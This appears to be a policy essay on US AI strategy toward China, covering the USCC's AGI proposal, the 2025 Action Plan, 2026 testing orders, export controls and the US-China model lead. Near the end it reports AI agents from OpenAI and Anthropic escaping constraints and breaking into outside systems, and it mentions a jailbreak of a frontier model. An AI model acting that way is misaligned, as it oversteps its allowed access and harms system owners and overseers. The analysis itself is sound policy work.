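The commissioners' account of Chinese industrial policy also raises doubts about a state program for AGI. They describe the results of China's state support as mixed. They say it has helped new industries grow very large but has the inefficiencies of central planning, and that China struggles to turn research into groundbreaking innovations. AGI would be such an innovation. The commissioners do credit Chinese state programs with some notable firsts, including a quantum telephone network, and an American program of contracts with competing private companies might avoid some of the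 faults. But they don't explain why an American program would get the benefits without the waste.

### Controlling what the program builds

The fifth premise is that the United States would have to keep others from taking its AGI and keep the AGI itself from acting against people's intentions. The two actions the commissioners recommend don't cover either requirement.

Theft should have been an obvious concern to the commissioners. They write in the same chapter that China has acquired American technology both legally and illegally, and they warn that China could use the cloud to gain access to advanced computing power located abroad. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a spy who copies the files has the model, although running it may take many chips. If the program succeeded and China copied the result within a month, American taxpayers would have funded AGI for both countries. A serious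 race would therefore need guarded laboratories and vetted staff, which cost money and slow people down, but the commissioners do not ask for any such measures.

The commissioners also say nothing about whether AGI would do what its operators want. Terms from AI safety appear in their report, but with other meanings. "Safety" appears mainly in a chapter on dangerous Chinese consumer goods. "Control" usually refers to exports or to the Communist Party's hold on the country, and "alignment" refers to bringing Chinese science into line with the Party's priorities.

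The commissioners ask for checks elsewhere in the report, but for nothing comparable on AGI, a system meant to outthink everyone alive. In their second key recommendation, they object that duty-free parcels enter the country with "less rigorous regulatory inspection". In the fifth, they want "prior approval and ongoing oversight" of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. Prior approval is a condition on speed, and they asked for it where the danger came from China.

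The proposal is a paragraph, not a bill, and Congress could have added safeguards to any law. The original Manhattan Project offers a model. Before the first test, its physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. A program that followed this example would work out the worst possible failure before each major step and stop if it couldn't rule that failure out. But AGI researchers would have a harder job, because the physicists could calculate from known nuclear reactions, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a system more capable than people would behave.

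There is also a safety case for a state program. Several American companies are racing one another, and each has reason to fear that a rival will release a model while it is still testing its own. A single national project could end that domestic race and use part of its lead for testing. The commissioners don't make this argument, and their proposal might not support it, because contracts with many companies could leave those companies racing as before, but with public money. To get the safety benefit, Congress would have to merge the leading efforts, or at least give one official the power to halt all of them.

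The commission's role may explain why its members asked for so much with so little supporting argument. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken compares the problems that occupy Congress every day to the "alligators closest to the boat" and says that the commission looks at the horizon or beyond it. On that view, the AGI recommendation was a way to make lawmakers think about AGI early. This is a fair reason to raise the subject without a finished plan, but it doesn't justify omitting loss of control, which was also a danger on the horizon in 2024.

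### Whether a declared race invites sabotage

A few months after the USCC's report, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues against an AGI Manhattan Project on strategic grounds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI and spent years warning against delay. That warning was mainly about adopting AI, so it is consistent with his later objection to a national race to build superintelligence.

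They object that the project would give China a reason to stop it before it finishes. If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was close to building a system that outperforms people at everything, they would see two possible outcomes, both terrible for China. The United States might keep control of the system and be able to dominate China permanently, or it might lose control and the system might harm everyone, including the Chinese.

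A rival would also have the means to sabotage the project. Spies could follow the work, and hackers could corrupt a training run or damage a power supply. If that failed, missiles could destroy a data center, which is too large to hide and uses as much electricity as a city. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project wrongly assumes that rivals will let it succeed.

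The original Manhattan Project was better protected than the proposed one. Germany and Japan could not reach the laboratory at Los Alamos and didn't know how far the work had gone. By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its proposal in a public report and used the word "racing".

The best reply to the sabotage objection is that the risk exists with or without a government program. Private companies already train the most capable models in large, visible data centers. If Beijing came to fear American AGI, it would have as much reason to attack a company's data center as a government one, and the government could probably defend its own better. A missile strike on American soil would also risk nuclear war, which might frighten Chinese leaders more than AI whose capabilities they can only guess at. A rival also has less reason to destroy a project if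 it can steal the results. The Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb project through its spies and chose to copy the bomb rather than try to destroy the project.

This reply works well against the threat of missiles but less well against covert sabotage. A corrupted training run is hard to trace and unlikely to start a war, and a few of them could delay the program by as many months as it was meant to gain. Sabotage might also make AGI more dangerous if engineers under attack cut back on testing to make up lost time.

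Defenders of the program can't easily dismiss the fear of sabotage by saying that Chinese leaders don't take AGI seriously enough to attack the program. Such leaders would be unlikely to race for AGI either, and the program's third premise would then fail. To keep that premise, the defenders would have to argue that Beijing wants AGI badly enough to race but fears retaliation too much to interfere. That is possible, but it would have to remain true for years, including the last months before an American success, when Beijing would have the most to lose by waiting.

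A rival's reaction depends largely on how a government pursues AGI. Contracts for computing power look much like ordinary industrial policy, but declaring a race to a finish line gives the rival reason to think it is about to lose something forever, and the declaration does not speed up the work. The USCC could have asked for the contracts and the DX rating without naming the program after the one that produced the atomic bomb.

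### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the program the commission proposed. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it instead told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, to study where the technology is going and how the department should govern it.

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a program that combines government supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The order compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its aim is scientific discovery, not a race to acquire AGI. The Action Plan, released four months earlier, had left private companies to build frontier models.

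The commission dropped the proposal within a year. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and none of the public ones proposes an AGI program. The eighth only refers to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China. The commissioners could have renewed the AGI proposal there, but a program that needs large appropriations and contracts with well-known companies would be hard to promote in secret.

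In 2025 the commissioners made a similar argument about quantum computing, but supported it more fully than they had the AGI proposal. They asked Congress to set a "Quantum First" goal by 2030, because being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". They named cryptography, drug discovery and materials science as the fields in which the country should lead, and warned that a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data. They also acknowledged that they were presuming, for the purposes of the recommendation, that China is racing and probably hiding its best work. The AGI proposal had not stated its assumptions openly, which made them harder for readers to evaluate.

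The commissioners' main AI proposal in 2025 was meant to slow China down. It would end exports to China of advanced chips above a certain computing power. Chinese customers could only rent access to them through the cloud, from providers that verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. The commissioners also wanted tracking technology on export-controlled chips and rewards for whistleblowers. Slowing a rival is more compatible with safety than speeding up at home, because it lengthens the American lead without cutting American testing short. However, the commissioners did not ask for the extra time to be spent on testing.

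In their 2025 list, the commissioners did ask for haste with robots and drones. They called for a task force under the national security adviser to help the Pentagon "rapidly prototype and deploy" autonomous systems, including in combat. They complained of "pilot programs and bureaucratic delays" and warned of a lost advantage "that may prove impossible to recover". In the same entry, they asked the State Department to lead allied work on arms control for autonomous weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security to set mandatory cybersecurity standards after assessing the risks of Chinese-made systems in critical infrastructure. Both are safety measures of a kind, but neither would require American drones to be tested before deployment.

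By March 2026 the commission's staff were describing a contest to which the AGI program would be poorly suited. Luong writes that China hopes to lead through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model. She adds that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply human-level intelligence. If she is right, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose customers and influence over technical standards to cheap Chinese models. A believer in AGI would answer, relying again on the second premise, that none of this will matter once one country has a system that surpasses everyone.

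The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's summary, the report proposes requiring an independent assessment and a time-limited permit for designated uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing capacity that American users need. The summary mentions no AGI program, but it doesn't cover all 30 recommendations.

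Like the DX rating, the chip rule is meant to put American buyers ahead of others when supplies are short. The rule on open-weight models is the kind of check that the AGI program lacked, but it would not apply to an American model, however capable. The commissioners want it because Chinese models could leak data or weaken cybersecurity.

Randall Schriver and Kuiken, the commission's chair and vice chair in 2026, were among the 12 members who voted for the 2024 report, so a change of membership does not explain why the proposal faded.

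## The 2025 AI Action Plan's treatment of safety as part of winning

The White House published the Action Plan eight months after the USCC called for a race to AGI. The plan includes safety work that the USCC had left out, but it justifies most of that work as a way to win. It therefore gives officials little guidance for cases where safety would slow the country down.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

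In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that the USCC later wanted to use for its proposed DX rating.

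Biden's order required companies to report test results to the government, but it gave no official the power to stop a release. A developer whose model had just helped a tester plan a chemical attack could report the result and release the model that afternoon. In the Action Plan, the White House complains that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is accurate in that the regime did not exist yet.

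In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage its risks. He asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release if the developers agreed. A companion framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

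Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in the order that commissioned the Action Plan, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his goal of dominance. He did not revoke the memorandum by name, but he ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda.

The developers' duty to report ended with the order, but voluntary testing continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it for scrutiny, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

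Some rules for the government's own use of AI survived too. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for civilian agencies but kept a requirement to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets medical care, before using them. If a system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules can limit how quickly agencies adopt AI, but they don't apply to national security systems or private developers.

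### The safety measures in the plan

The 2025 AI Action Plan has three pillars. Under "innovation", agencies are to remove rules that slow private developers and use more AI themselves. Under "infrastructure", they are to make it easier to build data centers, chip factories and power plants. Under "diplomacy and security", they are to sell American AI to allies, tighten export controls and oppose burdensome rules in international bodies. Each pillar includes some measures relevant to catastrophic risk.

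| Measure | Agencies in charge | Binding on companies? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No | Unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake |
| Better evaluations | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Energy Department and others | No, though regulators may later use them | Tests measure reliability and performance |
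| Tests for weapons and cyber risks | CAISI, with expert agencies | No | American models preview what adversaries will soon have |
| Screening of DNA orders | Office of Science and Technology Policy for data sharing; no lead agency for the screening rule | Only through customers with federal research funding | AI could help someone make a pathogen |
| Incident response | NIST, the cybersecurity agency and others | No | Critical services must keep running if AI fails |

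The AI Action Plan calls for a new research program on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given answer, which the plan acknowledges developers often can't do. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if it works against its operators, and robustness research makes systems harder to trick. The plan also proposes a "hackathon" in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. Control research is its most direct answer to loss of control, but the plan never describes that danger and mentions only that unpredictable systems are hard to use.

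For evaluations, the AI Action Plan calls for guidelines for agencies, meetings of researchers at least twice a year, and secure sites for testing new systems. It also suggests that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Companies could eventually be required to pass some of these tests. A medical regulator, for example, might refuse to approve a diagnostic system that fails one. But such a rule would cover only one use of AI in one regulated industry, and a company could release a frontier model to the public without being subject to any rule of this kind.

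CAISI's tests come closer to addressing the worst cases of misuse. Its staff are to work "in partnership with" developers to test models for cyberattack abilities and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Action Plan defines no failing result and sets no consequence for a model that does badly. It might not need either, given its stated reason for testing. If American models are a few months ahead of everyone else's, testing one shows the government what its enemies will soon be able to do. That is useful intelligence even if the company releases the model the next day.

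The biosecurity measure is the firmest. Many companies make DNA to order, and a careful supplier checks both the customer's identity and whether the sequence matches a dangerous pathogen. The White House wants to require every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that check, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A university that buys elsewhere could lose its grants. The rule would not cover privately funded laboratories, so a determined buyer could still look for a careless supplier. Biden's order had led to a similar rule, which Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace.

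Biosecurity is also the clearest exception to the plan's usual reasoning. The AI Action Plan calls for screening because people might use AI to make pathogens, which would be a reason to screen even if China had no AI. It doesn't claim that screening will help the United States beat China.

The plan calls for agencies to add AI incidents to their existing playbooks for cyberattacks and to encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. It doesn't require companies to report failures of their own systems to the government.

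The plan also addresses theft, which the USCC's commissioners had ignored in their AGI proposal. The White House wants data centers for military and intelligence work that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and it tells security agencies to help private developers protect their work. Guarding a model from spies serves both safety and competition, since it keeps a dangerous system out of other hands and preserves the American lead.

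### The measures for speed

The plan's measures to speed up AI development give agencies something to cancel, withhold or approve more often than its safety measures do. The budget office is to work with all agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Federal Trade Commission is to review investigations begun under Biden and, where appropriate, seek to change past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Agencies are to exempt many data center projects from full environmental review, speed up other permits and offer federal land for construction.

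The AI Action Plan uses federal funding to pressure states over their AI laws. It tells agencies that give out AI-related funds to consider a state's AI laws and limit funding if those laws might make the money less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that are not unduly restrictive, but it doesn't say whether a law requiring safety tests would qualify.

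The plan also supports open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards. It says that the decision to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer". Of the plan's measures for speed, this one fits worst with its safety measures. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, even if CAISI finds a week after release that the model gives good advice on making a virus. The plan could have asked developers to submit open-weight models for testing before release, but it covers these models and testing in separate chapters and doesn't connect them.

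Under the plan, agencies are to contract only with frontier developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". So the White House was willing to use the government's buying power to change how companies build models, and it could have also required those models to pass a test for weapons-related risks.

Trump signed three executive orders carrying out parts of the plan on the day it was released. They covered data center permits, ideological neutrality in government purchases, and exports of American AI, but none addressed catastrophic risk.

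### Whether reliability is enough

The drafters' main argument for safety research has four steps:

1. The United States must use AI throughout its armed forces to stay ahead.
2. Commanders can't rely on a system whose behavior they can't predict when lives are at stake.
3. The developers of today's frontier systems often can't predict or explain what those systems do.
4. Research that makes AI more predictable therefore helps the United States win.

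This argument resembles the 2021 commission's claim that testing speeds adoption, and it has the same strength. Suppose the Navy wants a model to tell fishing boats from missile boats. In trials, the model classifies the same boat differently when the sun is behind it, and its developers can't work out why. A sensible captain wouldn't let it choose targets. An interpretability researcher who finds the cause makes the model safer and gets it onto ships sooner, so the argument is right in this case.

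Suppose an American company finishes a model in March. CAISI finds that it can guide a chemistry graduate through the hardest steps of making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get around the company's filters. Better filters would take four months, and a Chinese company is two months behind. The argument from reliability does not justify delaying the release, because this model is reliable, and it is dangerous because its answers are correct.

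A defender of the plan could reply that the company can give the model to the armed forces and a few trusted firms before releasing it to the public, so the country's defenses would not be delayed. This would work well against misuse, but the company would lose four months of sales, and the White House counts commercial reach as part of winning. It would do little to prevent loss of control, because a system that might escape its operators is already dangerous inside the first trusted firm.

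Another reply is that a massacre carried out with the help of an American model would turn the public against AI and slow the country by far more than four months, so safety would again help the US win. But this persuades only people who think such a massacre is fairly likely. An official who puts the chance at one in a thousand could accept the argument and still release the model, because withholding it would certainly cause a delay.

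The Chinese company might also release an equally dangerous model in May, in which case waiting until July would prevent only two months of harm. Whether those two months matter depends on how people use them, such as whether chemical suppliers tighten their checks. The plan contains no rule for weighing any of this, so the decision would fall to the company considering the delay, which has the most to gain from a release.

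When the plan came out, Anthropic welcomed its support for research on interpretability and control but said the government should also require developers to publish information about their safety testing. A coalition that included labor and consumer groups issued a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the White House of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules.

The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, and the word "safety" occurs only in "safety-critical". This wording fits with the renaming of the AI Safety Institute a month earlier and reflects the administration's politics. It is weak evidence about the plan's substance, because the plan addresses control and robustness, which are central subjects of AI safety research under any name. The more serious complaint is that, under the plan, no test result would delay a frontier model.

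Supporters of the plan can answer that officials should learn to measure a danger before they regulate it. In 2025 the tests for dangerous abilities were immature, so a binding rule might have blocked harmless models and missed harmful ones. On this view, the plan was a first stage, and binding rules could follow once the tests improved.

### State laws after the plan

Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats Trump's later order on frontier models as building on this one.

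But a president can't repeal state laws, and states kept passing new ones on AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws requiring transparency plans and critical incident reports. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process to validate AI auditors. By then, the firmest general safety duties on American developers probably came from the states, which the White House had wanted to restrain.

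### A testing window of 30 days

Trump signed the administration's first order on testing frontier models a little over ten months after the plan. He had been due to sign it on 21 May 2026, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but he called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, one of the three advisers who had signed the Action Plan. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

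He signed a revised version on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
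3. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defenses.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The limit fell to 30 days after the White House postponed the signing over concerns about competitiveness, as Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports. Officials rarely put a number on the trade-off between speed and testing, as they did here. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the final order "gets the balance right". Thirty days may well be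 enough to run a set of hacking tasks, but it is short for finding a rare failure that appears only after weeks of use.

The order can't make a company wait 30 days before releasing a model. Developers may decline to take part, and those that do take part may release their models whatever the testers find. The government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. According to Lennett, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

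The order is also narrower than the Action Plan. A model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The plan put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the agencies that design the process consult the Commerce Department. CAISI's voluntary tests continued. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for security testing, though the details later disappeared from its website, according to Reuters.

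### The government takes two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, dated 12 June, requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was much closer to licensing than the order was. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

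Mythos 5 is very good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards for public use. The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found it.

Anthropic called the problem minor. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

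The objection has merit. Testers will probably find some jailbreak for every model, so a workable rule needs a threshold for how much new harm a jailbreak must make possible before a model is taken offline. If other models offered the same help, taking Fable offline prevented little. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in claiming that they did, and the government did not publish its evidence.

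On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

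This is the closest real equivalent of the nerve agent example. For more than two weeks, officials chose to keep a leading American model off the market because of a safety concern, while Chinese developers kept working. The government can therefore make speed conditional on safety under existing law when it wants to, but the episode doesn't amount to a policy. The department acted after the model's release, under a law meant for exports, and published no standard that other developers could follow. No rule would require the next commerce secretary to act, even on a worse jailbreak.

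In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners that officials had approved. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", Gold reports. The request was voluntary only in a formal sense, because officials had just forced a competitor to switch off its best models.

### Runaway agents and a promise from six companies

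In July 2026, autonomous AI systems built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. It was the first in a series of incidents in which the company's systems escaped their constraints, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

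These incidents exposed a gap in the administration's approach. Trump had argued that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, and his June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution is a reasonable defense against misuse, but a prosecutor usually has to show that somebody meant to break in, which is hard when the agents acted in ways their developers did not intend.

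Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four things:

- to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways"
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works
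- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- to put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results

The Accord goes further in substance than the Action Plan. It covers training as well as release, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. It also covers systems that act against their developers' intentions, a danger the Action Plan treats mainly as a research problem.

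The Accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord also sets no common testing method and gives the government no role in appointing auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore look for an auditor who is easy to satisfy.

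The signatories promise to fix the problems they find, but not necessarily before releasing a model. Suppose an auditor discovers in April that a company's monitoring misses a quarter of its agents' unauthorized logins, and the company plans to launch a new model in May. It could launch on schedule, repair the monitoring in August and still claim to have kept its promise. A cautious board might insist on waiting, but the Accord doesn't require it.

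Companies that agree to slow down together may also face antitrust suits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A law that required all developers to wait for the same test would remove both this risk and the risk that a developer loses customers by waiting alone.

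In a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that there may eventually be good reason to write the four promises into law. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, among them internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation, but had not passed it by late October. Requiring an evaluation would give the government more leverage than the Accord does, but it would make speed conditional on safety only if a bad result also delayed the release.

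### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The name of the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, therefore refers to AI in general, not only to machines that surpass people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

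The Super Intelligence Force has two tasks that bear on safety. Its members will review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures involving AI, and recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They also have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play. The review comes more than a year after the Action Plan told agencies, in July 2025, to prepare for AI incidents.

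The review of existing powers could matter more than it sounds. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can use an old export law to take a model offline. Clayton's group could propose a published standard for using the law that way again, or conclude that the department never should. Nothing in Trump's announcement indicates which it will do. He told the force to ensure that the country "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of Americans, but he didn't say which comes first if the two conflict.

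The Action Plan treats safety as a means of winning, but Jay Clayton has outlined the reverse argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that being first "will better enable us to address those risks". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes his remarks at greater length.

His version is convincing for attacks by other countries. If a Chinese model could find flaws in American power stations, it would help a great deal to have already found and repaired them with a better American model. His version is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. The Action Plan itself expects American frontier models to show new dangers before any others do. The first country to build a system it can't control has no earlier case to learn from, and it has less time to study the system if it is also trying to stay ahead.

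## How large the American lead is, and whether China is racing

How long American developers can study a dangerous system without losing their lead depends partly on how far behind their Chinese competitors are. All three documents assume that the United States could lose its lead by being cautious, but each refers to a different lead.

The NSCAI wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics. Each generation is a manufacturing process that fits more transistors onto a chip than the one before. The USCC wanted the United States to reach AGI first, a goal it would meet even if it got there only a week before China. The Action Plan opens with a statement in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal with no defined endpoint.

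If every American company stopped training new models for six months, the pause would hardly affect the NSCAI's target, because chip factories would keep working. It might let China reach AGI first, depending on how close China was. It would probably fail the Action Plan's standard, because a Chinese model that matched the best American ones would be a challenge even if American companies pulled ahead again a month later.

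The American lead is easiest to compare across areas when measured as the time China would need to reach the present American level. That time differs greatly between models, computing power and deployment.

### The lead in models

Testers usually measure this lead by giving a Chinese model a set of tasks and finding when an American model first did equally well. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index and compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. This is a fair stand-in for comparing the two countries because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

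Two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI had found a longer lag for an earlier Chinese model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* covers only hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks for the models to attack. The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also covers hacking.

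| Tester and date | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with American models, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on network attacks |
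| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public questions can leak into training data, and some have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. The post also says private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose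 versions may perform worse than the originals.

The top American and Chinese models are nearly tied in rankings based on people's preferences. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464 (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). DIGITIMES's *Stanford AI report* describes models from the two countries as taking turns at the top. But votes on everyday requests, such as a recipe or a cover letter, are weak evidence of whether a model could do months of research or hack into a power company.

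How large the American lead appears depends on the measure used, as the reception of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released the model in July 2026, and voters on Arena preferred it to the best American models for building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as the end of the lead. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, but by September newer models had pushed it to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

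A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous to a poorly defended business.

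In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China reported that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That would be a lag of five months instead of six, a smaller change than the committees' wording suggests. Epoch AI's broader index puts the same Chinese model six to seven months behind. The committees have better support for saying that, because GLM-5.3's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

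Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the American lead in models. The range is based on release dates, so it doesn't count any time that a company on either side holds a finished model before releasing it.

### Computing power and deployment

The lead in computing power is larger. The United States has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China about 15%, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a brief by the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI. China would need five times its current computing power to match the present American level, which would take a little over two years if it doubled its stock every year.

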